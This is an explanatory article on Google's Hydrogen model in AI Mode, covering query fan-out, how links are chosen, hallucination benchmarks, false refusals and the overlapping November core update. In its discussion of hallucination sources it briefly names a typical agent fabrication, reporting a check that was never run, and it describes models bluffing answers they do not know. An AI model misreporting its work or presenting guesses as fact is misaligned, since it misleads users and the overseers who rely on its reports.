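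Some of the other tests Google reported are closer to what people ask in Search. According to 송, Hydrogen scored 58.8% on HLE-Diamond, which Google says is the best in its class, and 55.8% on a test of legal research, where it tied for first place. Half of the HLE-Diamond questions test knowledge, but they are exam questions for specialists, and few people type anything like them into a search box. Someone comparing battery life or looking for a plumber needs current information more than expert knowledge.

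A more useful test would run the same few thousand real queries through AI Mode with the old and new models, then have people check the answers and links without knowing which model produced them. Google very likely runs tests like this before changing a default, but it doesn't appear to have published the results for Hydrogen.

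## How AI Mode turns a question into searches and a visual answer

The model also affects which pages AI Mode finds, because it writes the searches that AI Mode runs.

### Grounding and query fan-out

Grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation, means basing an answer on pages that a system has looked up. Google says in its guide for website owners that its ordinary ranking systems fetch relevant, up-to-date pages from its index, the stored record of the web that Search looks through.

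Query fan-out increases the number of lookups, and according to Google, the model writes the extra queries itself. In Google's example, a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model might search for the best herbicides, how to prevent weeds, and how to remove them without chemicals, a preference the user never stated.

The model first reads the question and determines whether it needs a search. Nikola Todorovic, who leads Google's SafeSearch team, said on a Google podcast that a model doesn't really need one to name the capital of France. If a search is needed, the model writes the sub-queries. These are probably much shorter than what the user typed, since *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found this to be true of ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots.

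Google then runs the sub-queries at the same time. In a podcast transcript published by Search Engine Journal, Todorovic called the retrieval and ranking underneath AI Overviews "the old school". AI Mode has newer infrastructure and its own fan-outs, but it still runs on Search.

Google has published less about how its systems choose passages from the pages they find. According to its guide, the systems can pick out the relevant part of a page that covers several topics, so the model presumably receives extracts rather than always whole pages. The model writes its answer from this material.

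Google's *AI features and your website* says the company's models identify more supporting pages while generating the response, so the links don't all have to come from the first set of searches. A link may therefore lead to a page that agrees with a sentence rather than the page the model used to write it.

Google hasn't disclosed how many sub-queries a typical question produces. The only indication of scale comes from Deep Search, a slower research feature for AI Mode, which can run hundreds of searches for one report, according to *AI in Search* (Reid, 2025).

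### A trip question with a typo

The following question is invented, as are the sub-queries and times in the table. Someone types "3 days in lisbon in march with my mum, wheelchair user, quite hotel under €150, one day trip by train". The request has four requirements: wheelchair access, a quiet hotel, a price limit and a day trip by train. Because "quite" is a real word, a program that only looks for misspelt words would miss the typo, so the model has to infer "quiet" from the context.

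| Sub-query | What it covers | Search time |
|---|---|---|
| step-free hotels Lisbon | Access | 0.4 seconds |
| quiet hotels Lisbon guest reviews | Noise | 0.5 seconds |
| Lisbon hotels March under €150 | Price | 0.9 seconds |
| wheelchair accessible day trips from Lisbon by train | Train trip and access | 0.6 seconds |
| three days in Lisbon with a wheelchair | Plans for the other days | 0.4 seconds |

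If the model treats "quite" as a filler word and never writes the second sub-query, the answer could still look excellent, with links to three hotels that have lifts and cost less than €150. One of them might be above a street of bars, and the user wouldn't know until the first night. Owen points out that a human assistant would mention which lookup had turned up little, while a merged answer presents weak and strong findings together without saying which are which.

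A requirement can also be left out of a sub-query even when the model has identified all four. A search for day trips by train that doesn't mention the wheelchair would probably suggest Sintra, whose palaces stand on steep hills. The wheelchair matters for the trip as well as the hotel, so the fourth sub-query has to mention it again.

The hotel searches have a different problem. One finds step-free hotels, another quiet ones and a third cheap ones, but the three lists may have no hotel in common. The model then has to check individual hotels against all the conditions, or report that it found none that meets them all.

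### Why parallel searches save time

The five searches start together, so the last results arrive after 0.9 seconds, when the slowest search finishes. Running them one after another would take 2.8 seconds. A sixth search lasting half a second would raise that total to 3.3 seconds but wouldn't lengthen the parallel wait.

Adding searches makes it more likely that one of them is slow. If 5% of searches take more than a second, about 23% of questions with five searches will include at least one slow search. With twenty searches, it's 64%. Google could set a deadline and ignore late results, but the answer would lack whatever those searches found. More searches also give the model more text to read before it can answer.

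Parallel searches can't use each other's results. To check whether the lift in a particular hotel is working, the system first has to find the hotel, so it needs a second round of searches, which adds to the wait. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* found that ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek send several queries at once, while Claude sends one at a time over many rounds.

Searching step by step is slower but can find more evidence. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a model that searched this way found 50.4% of the evidence it needed, while a direct search returning the same number of pages found 37.1%. Google doesn't appear to have said how often AI Mode runs a second round of searches for an ordinary question.

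### What a new model can change

The next table separates the model's work from that of Google's index and ranking systems.

| Step | What performs it | Basis | What a new model can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the question | Model | Inferred | Which requirements and typos it catches |
| Writing sub-queries | Model | Google's documentation | Their wording, coverage and perhaps number |
| Running the searches | Index and ranking | Google's documentation | Nothing directly |
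| Choosing passages | Probably both | Mostly inferred | Which of the retrieved passages it uses |
| Writing the answer | Model | Google's documentation | Wording, layout and use of the evidence |
| Attaching links | Model, using indexed pages | Google's documentation | Which supporting pages it selects |

Hydrogen can't find a page that isn't in Google's index. If no website mentions whether a Lisbon hotel has a step-free entrance, a better model can at most report that the information is missing instead of guessing.

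The number of sub-queries may depend more on Google's instructions than on the model. In *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), researchers told a model to write at most five sub-queries per question. In one test set, it wrote exactly five for 98.6% of the questions, although two thirds of the questions in that set needed only two facts. If Google sets a similar limit, Hydrogen could run as many searches as the previous model but choose better ones.

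Choosing good sub-queries is hard. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* also compared searching with the user's original question and searching with sub-queries written by six models. The original question retrieved more of the needed evidence than any model's sub-queries did. On 809 questions, the gap was about 7 percentage points for the best model and 13 for the worst.

Google's system probably avoids much of this loss, because Todorovic described fan-out as adding searches to the user's own query, while the experiment searched with only the generated queries. But the differences between the six models suggest that changing the model can noticeably change the search results.

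### Instructions, tools and languages

Google says Search improved partly because Hydrogen follows instructions more closely. Some of these instructions come from the user, such as the €150 limit. Others, such as how to split a question or when to draw a table, presumably come from Google and are hidden from the user.

Some independent evidence suggests that this ability matters for fan-out. In *ParallelSearch* (2025), researchers instructed an existing search model, Search-R1, to run its searches in parallel. It began splitting questions but took as many rounds as before, and the researchers concluded that it couldn't follow the instruction properly. A model they had trained for the task finished within two rounds, compared with three to six for Search-R1. Google's explanation is therefore plausible, though the launch reports include no measurement of Hydrogen's fan-out.

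Tool calling matters because web search is only one of the tools available, and the model has to choose the right source for each part of the question. Fan-out can also draw on other data sources, according to Google's documentation, and Reid mentions Google's product database and live sports data. For the Lisbon trip, a current price from a hotel listing is more useful than one from last year's travel blog.

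To give the better answers in other languages that Google promises, the model needs good pages to draw on as well as a good understanding of the question. For a question in Finnish about Lisbon, the most useful pages may be in Portuguese or English, and Google doesn't appear to have explained which language the model searches in. For a question about rubbish collection in a small Finnish town, there may be only two or three relevant pages in any language. The launch reports give no results for individual languages, so it's unclear which ones benefit most.

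### Layouts and tools made for one question

In May 2025, Reid announced that Google would offer custom interactive charts for sports and finance, using the example of two baseball teams' home advantage. In November 2025, Google introduced generative UI (user interface), a much broader version, with Gemini 3. The model could now design a layout for each answer, combining text with images, tables and grids.

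It could also write a small program and place it in the answer. Google's examples were a simulation of three bodies moving under each other's gravity and a mortgage calculator for comparing two loans. The program can then recalculate each time the user changes a number, without the model writing a new answer. At first, only paying subscribers in the United States could use Gemini 3 in AI Mode, and they had to select it from the menu.

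Hydrogen's visuals seem similar to the earlier ones. Owen of The Verge reports that they include graphs and maps, and Stein's driving simulation is similar to the gravity simulation from a year earlier. The main differences are probably that Search uses visuals more often and that the programs work better. Hydrogen's progress in coding is most relevant to Search here, because a buggy calculator is worse than a paragraph of text.

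Google illustrated the launch with a picture comparing two answers. According to the caption in Лазовский's article, the older answer came from Gemini 3.5 Flash, which suggests that 3.5 Flash, not 3.8, was the previous default in AI Mode. But Google chose the example, and the launch reports don't cover how often answers include a visual or how often people find one useful.

### When a table helps

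A table works well when several options share measurable features and the figures are comparable. The laptop shopper can compare weight, price and screen size much faster in a table than in three paragraphs. A missing figure is also easier to notice, as long as the model leaves the cell empty.

A table can hide differences in how reliable its entries are, because every cell looks the same. In a table of Lisbon hotels, the price might come from a listing updated that morning, while "quiet" might come from a single guest review written three years ago. The model could write in a paragraph that one guest found the hotel quiet, but in a table this easily becomes "Noise: low", next to a price that is accurate to the euro. Owen warns that automatic tables can make a guess look like fact and advises checking every figure.

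Scores are especially risky. If the model rates the hotels 8.7 and 8.4 for accessibility, the user will probably prefer the first, even if no one has measured anything. A useful table would give the date and source of each figure and show "not found" where the search found nothing.

Calculators have a similar weakness. A 30-year mortgage of $300,000 costs $1,798.65 a month at 6% interest and $1,995.91 at 7%. If the model fills in an outdated rate, the monthly payment could be wrong by almost $200 even though the arithmetic is correct. Users can correct the rate if it is visible and adjustable, which is an advantage over a fixed table, but they can't easily add a cost that the model left out, such as a fee for paying the loan off early.

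### The "broader range" of links

The launch reports don't give the number of links, cited sites or sub-queries before and after the change, so no published figures support Google's claim of a broader range.

Google has made similar claims before. In May 2025 it said fan-out would help people discover more of the web, and in November 2025 it said Gemini 3 would run "even more searches" and find content that Search had previously missed. Each claim may have been true, but without figures readers can't tell how large the improvements were.

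"Broader" is also ambiguous. It could mean that an answer contains more links, that it links to more websites, or that AI Mode cites more websites across all its answers. If the Lisbon answer went from 8 links to 12 but they all led to the same four travel sites, it would contain more links without linking to more websites.

Before Hydrogen became the default, seoClarity, a company that sells search-marketing software, compared AI Mode's citations with the top 20 ordinary search results. AI Mode cited at least one of those 20 pages for 68% of topics, and in those cases it cited an average of three. It cited the first-ranked page only 27% of the time.

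AI Mode may still use Google's ranking. A page about step-free hotels might rank low for the full Lisbon question but first for the sub-query about access. Studies that compare citations only with the results for the original question can't detect this.

Estimates of how much AI Overview citations overlap with the top search results depend heavily on the method. Ahrefs' *38% of AI Overview Citations Pull From The Top 10* reports that the share of citations from the top 10 results fell to 38% from about 76% in July 2025. BrightEdge's *AI Overviews at the One-Year Mark* puts it at about 17%. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), which covered 55,393 trending searches in March and April, found that about 70% of the cited domains also appeared on the first page of results. Because it compares whole websites, it counts a match even when the Overview and the results page link to different articles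 on the same site, which alone would make its figure higher.

AI Mode and AI Overviews also cite largely different pages. Ahrefs compared their answers to the same US searches in September 2025 and found that only 13.7% of the cited pages were the same, according to Outpace SEO's *Citation Differences in Google AI Overviews vs AI Mode*. jc-aiwiki, a site that summarises search studies, gives the sample size as 540,000 pairs of answers. Findings about AI Overviews are therefore a poor guide to the links in AI Mode.

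Some of AI Mode's links lead back to Google. WrittenlyHub's *Google AI Mode Is Its Own Biggest Source* reports on a study of 1.3 million citations by the search-marketing company SE Ranking, in which google.com accounted for 17.4%, up from 5.7% in June 2025. Of the google.com citations, 59% (about one in ten of all citations) led to another page of Google results. Counting these links would exaggerate how much of the web AI Mode shows.

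Hydrogen's effect would be hard to isolate even with a careful count of how often a site appears before and after 12 November. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) divides any change in that count into the part that comes from the system running different searches and the part that comes from the same searches having a different outcome.

Suppose the old model searched for train trips in 40% of Lisbon questions, and a railway site appeared in half of those answers, or 20% of all answers. The new model runs that search 80% of the time, and the site appears in 60% of those answers, or 48% of all answers. Searching for train trips more often accounts for 24 points of the increase ((0.8 − 0.4) × 0.6). The site's higher rate of appearance when that search is run accounts for the other 4 points (0.4 × (0.6 − 0.5)). A change in Google's ranking could have caused those 4 points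 even if the model had stayed the same.

On 15 October, Google announced clearer links and more context about sources in AI Mode and AI Overviews (Budaraju, 2026, *More ways to connect with the web from Search*). The core update began two days before Hydrogen arrived. An outside count comparing early October with late November would include the effects of both changes as well as Hydrogen's.

Google's own tests don't have this problem. Todorovic confirmed that human raters compare the old and new versions of Search side by side, including AI features, and that senior staff review the ratings before a launch. Google could also publish how many different websites each model cites in these tests.

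## What "fewer hallucinations" means and how far it has been tested

Google says Hydrogen fabricates claims less than a fifth as often as 3.8 Flash. iMagazine and Digital Matters both repeat the figure, but neither says which test produced it, how many questions the test included or what either model's rate was. Digital Matters does note that the figure comes from Google.

Both sites list the claim of fewer hallucinations with Hydrogen's speed and its Terminal-Bench score, so it compares two models, not two versions of Search. It probably comes from Kavukcuoglu's post about the model. Stein doesn't appear to have promised fewer errors in the post about Search.

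### What a fivefold reduction leaves open

A ratio doesn't show how common fabrication was to begin with. If 3.8 Flash fabricated something in 10 of every 100 answers, Hydrogen would do so in fewer than 2, and a person who asks 1,000 questions a year would see at least 80 fewer bad answers. If 3.8 Flash's rate was 1 in 100, the same person would see about 8 fewer.

The size of the improvement also depends on whether Google counted false statements per answer or the share of statements that are false. Suppose 3.8 Flash writes 20 statements per answer and 5% are false, while another model writes 10 and 2% are false. The second model makes 0.2 false statements per answer instead of 1, a fivefold reduction, but its error rate per statement is only 2.5 times lower. The remaining factor of two comes from writing half as many statements.

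The claim has at least two plausible sources. One is Google's internal test of honesty in AI agents, on which Hydrogen scored 96.7%. If the other 3.3% were fabrications, 3.8 Flash would have had to fail more than 16.5% of the time for the claim to hold. A typical fabrication by an agent is to report a check it never ran, which has little to do with answering a question about laptops. Another plausible source is a test of factual knowledge such as AA-Omniscience, on which Google's newest models do unusually well.

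The choice of baseline may also have contributed to the reported reduction in hallucinations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the model card for the older model, describes advances in software engineering and in knowledge work done by agents. Google didn't present factual reliability as one of that model's strengths, so it may have left a lot of room for improvement.

### Four ways an answer can be wrong

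"Hallucination" can cover four kinds of failure, and a better model reduces some of them much more than others. The Lisbon trip from the previous section can illustrate each.

AI Mode might write that a hotel has a step-free entrance when none of the pages it retrieved mentions the entrance. Most people use "hallucination" to mean an invented fact like this. A better model can reduce these errors directly, by stating that the information wasn't found.

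The model might also misread a correct source. The hotel's page might state that the lift is out of service until April, and AI Mode might tell a person travelling in March that the hotel has a lift. Better reading helps with this as well. Vectara, a company that sells search software, measures a similar kind of error by giving models a document to summarise and checking the summary against it. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) lists hallucination rates between 3.3% and 7% for three models on that test.

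A statement can also be true when its link doesn't support it. Suppose the hotel does have a step-free entrance, but the link leads to a page that lists only room prices. The traveller has the right information but can't check it there, and couldn't detect a false claim that way either. A better model may choose more suitable links.

In the remaining case, the model reads and cites the page correctly, but the page is wrong. The hotel may have moved its accessible rooms to another building two years ago and never updated its website. The best-known example is the 2024 AI Overview that recommended putting glue on pizza, based on an old Reddit joke. Search Engine World's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* mentions it as something everyone assumes is long past. A stronger model can sometimes recognise a joke or an old date, or notice that two pages disagree. But if the only available page is wrong and looks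 sensible, the model has almost no way to detect the error, and the fix has to come from the ranking systems or the website's owner.

Google's word "fabricated" best fits the invented entrance. It might loosely cover the misread lift, but it almost certainly doesn't cover the bad link or the outdated page.

### How AA-Omniscience counts hallucinations

AA-Omniscience is the most widely quoted test of this kind. The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software engineering, according to Artificial Analysis's methodology page. Models answer from memory, without a search tool. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades each reply against the reference answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

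The hallucination rate is the share of incorrect answers among all responses that weren't fully correct, including partial answers and cases where the model declined to answer.

Suppose two models are each asked 100 questions and each get 50 right. The first answers 40 wrongly and declines 10, so its hallucination rate is 40 out of the 50 it didn't get right, or 80%. The second answers 8 wrongly and declines 42, so its rate is 16%. Both models get the same number right, but the second has a fifth of the hallucination rate because it is better at declining questions it can't answer correctly.

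Google's Gemini 4 Argon comes very close to the second hypothetical model. In September, Artificial Analysis tested it on the older version of the benchmark and found 50% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 15%, which works out at 7 or 8 wrong answers in 100. Argon's accuracy was five points lower than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an earlier Google model, but Artificial Analysis still named lower hallucinations as one of the main reasons for Argon's high overall score.

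The next table shows results per 100 questions on version 1.1. Artificial Analysis published the hallucination rates and net scores (right answers minus wrong ones) in October. The other columns are rounded figures calculated from these and from the accuracy figures it gave for Google's models.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
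| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 48 |

Claude Opus 5.5 has by far the highest hallucination rate of the three, but it also answers the most questions correctly. Someone who can easily check answers might prefer it, while others would be better off with Carbon. Argon gives the fewest wrong answers but leaves half of the questions unanswered. Artificial Analysis reports accuracy separately because a model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and be useless.

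### Common misreadings of the rate

When Gemini 3 Flash came out in December 2025, its hallucination rate of 91% made headlines. VICE's *Google’s Gemini 3 Flash Is Smart, Fast, and Weirdly Dishonest* explained that this didn't mean the model was inaccurate. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* described the actual problem, that the model almost always bluffs when it doesn't know the answer. An older results page from Artificial Analysis puts its accuracy at 54%, among the highest at the time. Out of 100 questions, it therefore got about 54 right, gave wrong answers to about 42 (91% of the other 46), and declined about 4. An error rate of 42% on hard questions is still bad, but it is less than half the headline figure.

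Voss made a similar mistake in November, treating the rate as a share of all questions by reporting that Gemini 4 Carbon hallucinates on 4.2% of factual questions. The figure also appears to be for Argon, since Artificial Analysis had reported rates of 11% for Carbon and 4% for Argon two weeks earlier. Argon's 4% rate means that it answered about 2% of the questions incorrectly.

Comparing rates across versions of the benchmark can also mislead. Argon's rate fell from 15% on the original AA-Omniscience in September to 4% on version 1.1 in October, although there was no new model and its accuracy barely moved, from 50% to 48%. GPT-6 Astra's rate went from 51% to 50% over the same period. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis halved the number of questions from 6,000. It dropped those that had become too easy and the 600 it had already made public, wrote some new ones, and corrected others that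 were ambiguous or contained errors. A cautious model makes few mistakes, so a handful of faulty questions could account for a large share of them. Google may also have adjusted Argon between the two tests.

### Where Hydrogen and 3.8 Flash probably stand

The launch coverage gives no AA-Omniscience rate for Hydrogen or 3.8 Flash. Both rates almost certainly exist, because the benchmark is part of the Intelligence Index and both models have index scores. Until someone compares them, the rates of Google's other models give the best indication.

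| Model | When | Hallucination rate | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash and 3 Pro | November 2025 | 88% | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 91% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 61% | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 2026 | 15% | 1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% | 1.1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 11% | 1.1 |

The figures for November 2025 come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, which noted that Gemini 3 Pro had more factual knowledge than its predecessors but was just as unlikely to express uncertainty. Other companies' models had the same problem. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark, even the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones.

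Google's models changed a lot within a year, mostly with 3.5 Flash and Gemini 4. If 3.8 Flash was still near the 61% of 3.5 Flash, a fivefold reduction would put Hydrogen at about 12%, close to Carbon and Argon. The claim is therefore believable if Google was referring to AA-Omniscience or a similar benchmark. It would be harder to believe if 3.8 Flash was already at 20%, because Hydrogen would then need to match Argon, the most cautious model in the table.

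A fall in the hallucination rate from 61% to 12% would also account for part of Hydrogen's higher score on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis gives one minus that rate a weight of 5% in the current index, so the fall would add about two and a half points. A model could gain those points just by declining questions that it used to get wrong.

For most AI Mode users, who came from 3.5 Flash, the starting point was the 61%, whatever the rate of 3.8 Flash was.

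### From a test without search to an answer in Search

It is reasonable to expect some improvement in AI Mode. A model that better detects gaps in its knowledge should search more often instead of answering from memory. It should also report more often that it found nothing about the hotel's entrance. But concluding from the test that AI Mode now makes a fifth as many mistakes requires several further assumptions, all of them doubtful.

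The conclusion assumes that a model which answers "I don't know" without search will also do so when it has twenty pages of search results that lack the answer. Without search, the model has to assess whether it learned the answer in training, whereas with search it has to assess whether the pages contain it. Nearly relevant pages make it easy to generate a plausible but unsupported answer. For example, a model could state that a hotel has a ramp because a review praised its "easy access".

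For a large cut in invented facts to reduce the total errors in Search by much, invented facts would also have to make up most of those errors. They may already be a small share, because grounding was meant to reduce them. The remaining errors are likely to include more misread pages, poor links and outdated websites.

The test questions would also have to resemble what people type into Google. AA-Omniscience tests precise facts with known answers, mostly of the kind a specialist would need, whereas a search like "which laptop should I buy?" has no single correct answer. Artificial Analysis describes the index that includes AA-Omniscience as an English-language suite, so the results are weak evidence of accuracy in other languages, such as Finnish.

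Finally, Google would have to run Hydrogen the same way in Search as in the test. AI Mode probably uses a lower thinking level than Google used for its published results, and less reasoning could make the model more likely to present a guess as fact or less likely to check its sources. An instruction from Google to be helpful and complete might also make it less cautious.

### What happens when search is on

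*HalluHard*, which Fan and colleagues published in February 2026, is closer to how people use AI search. It has 950 starting questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding, each with follow-up questions. The model must cite sources for its factual claims. A second AI system then looks up those sources, reads them in full where it can, including PDFs, and checks whether they support what the model wrote. This catches plausible claims that the cited sources don't support, which AA-Omniscience can't do because the models it tests don't cite sources.

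Claude Opus 4.5 with web search did best in the original results, but it still hallucinated in about 30% of cases, roughly half its rate without search. Search seems mostly to prevent references to sources that don't exist, while claims that go beyond what a real source supports remained common. The 30% isn't an estimate for Hydrogen, because the questions are deliberately hard and the models tested are now several generations old. But the results are relevant to Google's claim because they show that a system can find a genuine page and still misreport it.

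A 2026 analysis of Google's AI Overviews supports the same conclusion. The AI company Oumi did the analysis for The New York Times, using more than 4,000 short factual questions from a public test called SimpleQA. About 85% of the Overviews were accurate in October 2025, when Google was using a Gemini 2 model, and about 91% in February 2026, after the move to Gemini 3. But the share of accurate answers whose links didn't fully support them rose from just over a third to more than half. Google objected that the test contained mistakes and didn't reflect what people search for.

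Between the Gemini 2.5 models and Gemini 3, the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience stayed at about 90%, while the share of wrong Overviews fell from 15% to 9%. The two tests may not have used exactly the same model versions, but answers in Search seem to have become more accurate without any improvement in the hallucination rate, probably because the model knew more or Google's systems found better pages. If one can improve without the other, a better hallucination rate is weak evidence of better answers in Search. The links got worse over the same period, so a new model doesn't necessarily reduce every kind of error.

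The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC ran the largest human check, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, and published it in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and the Gemini app gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, while 20% of the answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information.

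Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of missing or misleading sources. The study tested the app, not AI Mode, and news is difficult because the facts change from day to day. It also used models from the first half of 2025, so Gemini may do much better now. But its results on a test like AA-Omniscience could improve fivefold without its sourcing getting any better.

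No independent check of AI Mode's accuracy with Hydrogen seems to have appeared by early December, three weeks after the launch. The BBC and Oumi studies each took months, so that isn't surprising.

### How errors add up in a long answer

Google promises that Search will now handle questions with several parts, and small error rates matter most in answers to such questions. If an answer has five parts and each is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole answer is right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). With ten parts, that falls to about 60%. For the five-part answer to be right 95% of the time, each part has to be right about 99% of the time.

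A true fivefold cut in all errors would achieve this, and the person planning the Lisbon trip would notice it. The error rate per part would fall from 5% to 1%, and the share of answers with at least one mistake from about 23% to 5%.

The improvement is smaller if Hydrogen reduces only invented facts. If these account for one of the five percentage points, and misread pages, poor links and wrong websites account for the other four, cutting invented facts to a fifth lowers the error rate per part from 5% to 4.2%. The whole answer is then right 81% of the time instead of 77%. This split is hypothetical, but any split in which most errors come from the pages or the links gives a similarly modest result.

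In practice, the parts of an answer aren't independent. If AI Mode relies on one outdated travel blog for the hotel, the price and the train, all three may be wrong together. When errors cluster like this, more answers are completely correct than the calculation predicts, but the incorrect ones contain more errors. Some parts also matter more than others. A traveller can tolerate a price that is €10 too low, but a mistake about the entrance could ruin the trip.

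The user can't see these percentages, and the correct parts of an answer may make a false part more convincing. If Hydrogen more often writes "I couldn't find this" for a part it can't support, that would help even if it gets no more parts right, because the traveller would know to phone the hotel.

### Needless refusals

A model can avoid mistakes by refusing to answer, so testing a claim about fewer fabrications also requires checking refusals. According to iMagazine, Google reported that Hydrogen's safety filters are much less oversensitive and that the share of false refusals on the medical test HealthBench Pro fell below 0.4%.

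This is probably the test that Artificial Analysis lists as HealthBench Professional, which has 525 questions. In one run, 0.4% would be two refusals, and a third refusal would raise the rate to almost 0.6%. The result is good, but it is based on very few cases unless Google ran the questions several times, as Artificial Analysis does. iMagazine doesn't give the rate for 3.8 Flash. The test's usual score measures how well a reply meets a list of medical criteria, so Google must have counted the refusals separately.

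Google's figure concerns a different kind of refusal from the one in AA-Omniscience. A model may decline a question about medicine doses because a filter flags the question as dangerous, or because the model lacks the information to answer it. The figure seems to count only refusals caused by the filter. A model could have almost no false refusals on HealthBench and still leave half of the AA-Omniscience questions unanswered, as Argon does.

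Whether a model should decline to answer depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, and the net score on AA-Omniscience rewards this threshold. If a wrong answer does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, as might be true of a dose for a child, the model should answer only when it is more than 95% sure. Most people would rather have a guess if they are asking for the name of an actor in an old film. You can't tell from a single hallucination rate whether a model adjusts its caution in this way.

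More cautious AI products may also be more accurate. Voss cites research by the marketing company First Page Sage, published in October, in which the AI platforms that declined to answer more often also hallucinated less overall. In the broadcasters' study, the four assistants refused fewer than 1% of questions, so they had little chance of avoiding mistakes on questions they couldn't answer well.

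Declining to answer does less harm in Search than in a chatbot, because AI Mode can run another search first and can still link to pages that might have the answer. The worst outcome is a refusal when a good page was available, and neither AA-Omniscience nor Google's HealthBench figure measures how often that happens.

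## The November core update and the effect on websites

AI Mode draws on pages from websites, many of which depend on visitors from Google for income. Their owners can't easily tell how Hydrogen affected those visits, because Google had begun changing how it ranks pages two days before it changed the model.

### Ranking pages and answering questions

Google defines core updates as "significant, broad changes to our search algorithms and systems". It makes them several times a year and says they don't target particular sites. In its documentation, Google compares an update to revising a list of 20 favourite restaurants that someone wrote in 2019. New places have opened since then and others have turned out better than expected, so a restaurant can drop off the list without having got worse. A website can lose visitors in the same way without having changed.

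In the Lisbon trip example, a core update can move a hotel guide from third place to ninth in the results for step-free hotels. A new model doesn't change that order, but it can change whether AI Mode runs the search and how it uses the pages.

The two kinds of change are connected because AI Mode and AI Overviews get their pages from Google's ranking systems. In late November, Google explained part of this in a new document, *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*. It describes AI features as "integrated directly with Google's core Search ranking and quality systems" (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*). For an AI Overview, Google's systems first check that the ranked results are relevant and then give the model snippets from those pages. When choosing which links to display, the systems weigh relevance and quality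 signals from the ranking against a clear layout and diverse sources.

Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, described much the same sequence on a podcast, Search Engine Land reported. The system starts with the full index and narrows tens of thousands of documents to a few, which the model then uses to write its response. A page has to get into the large pool of candidates and then pass a stricter ranking before it reaches the model.

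A small fall in the ranking can therefore have a large effect on AI answers. Suppose the model receives the top ten pages for a sub-query (an invented cut-off). A hotel guide that slips from eighth place to twelfth loses a few visitors from the ordinary results, where it probably had few to begin with, but it disappears from the AI answer. Its owner might attribute to Hydrogen a loss that the core update caused. If Hydrogen writes better sub-queries and AI Mode starts linking to the guide, the owner might just as easily credit the core update.

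### What changed, and when

Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google November 2026 Broad Core Update Is Done Rolling Out* that Google announced the core update on 10 November at about 1:07 pm Eastern time and marked it complete on 24 November at about 9:03 am. It applied to all regions and languages. The rollout took just under 14 days, an ordinary length for a core update. Google's status dashboard lists the March and May 2026 core updates at about 12 days each and the December 2025 update at 18 days.

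Several other things happened around the same time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October | Google announces more prominent links in AI answers | Clicks from AI answers |
| 27 October to early November | Unconfirmed ranking changes | Ranking |
| 9 November | New ads in AI Mode | Clicks within AI Mode |
| 10 November | Core update begins | Ranking, and the pages that AI answers draw on |
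| 12 November | Hydrogen becomes the default in AI Mode | Sub-queries, answers and links |
| 18 November | A rank tracker loses most of its data for hours | Outside measurements |
| 24 November | Core update ends | |
| 26 and 27 November | Thanksgiving and Black Friday | What people search for |

Schwartz (2026) noted in *Google Search Ranking Volatility November 9th?* that the ranking changes of late October lasted about a week and that there were signs of new movement just before the core update. Search Engine Land, where Schwartz is news editor, reported on 9 November that "multiturn" ads were rolling out in AI Mode, presumably ads for conversations with several questions. An ad can take a click from a website even if the ranking and the answer stay the same.

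Google doesn't appear to have said whether the core update and the new model were connected. It called the core update "a regular update" and presented Hydrogen separately, as a model upgrade. The simplest explanation is that two teams were on separate schedules, since Google also started core updates in November 2024 and December 2025. Schwartz was still annoyed by the timing, arguing that if the systems are so closely integrated, "these updates probably should not overlap".

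The core update and Hydrogen's release overlapped even more closely than their dates indicate. The update began on Tuesday, but Schwartz found that its effects first showed on Friday 13 November and that most people noticed them on Saturday. By then Hydrogen had been live for about a day. That day was the only time site owners might have seen the new model's effect without visible effects from the update, and one day of traffic is far too little for most sites to measure it.

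### What trackers and site owners reported

People outside Google usually follow a core update with rank trackers, which run a fixed set of searches every day and record how far each page has moved. When many pages move at once, the trackers report high volatility. They can detect a change in ranking but not its cause.

In *Google November 2026 Core Update Ranking Volatility*, Schwartz (2026) reported that Google was partly blocking rank-tracking tools in November, and suspected that this was why discussion of the update was more muted than usual. Together, the trackers showed the most movement on 14 November, but less than core updates normally cause. Southern (2026) reported in *Check Your Nov. 18 Rank Data Before Blaming The Core Update* that four days later, one tracker received only about a tenth of its usual Google results for several hours. Some of the pages it received instead were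 blocks, including a sign-in page, so a site that seemed to vanish from the rankings that day may not have moved.

So a quiet chart could mean that the update was small or that the tools measured a normal update poorly. Schwartz also found no clear second wave of changes, which core updates often have, though he said he might have missed it. By 29 November most of the tools showed little volatility, he reported in *Google Search Ranking Volatility Calm Before The Storm* (Schwartz, 2026).

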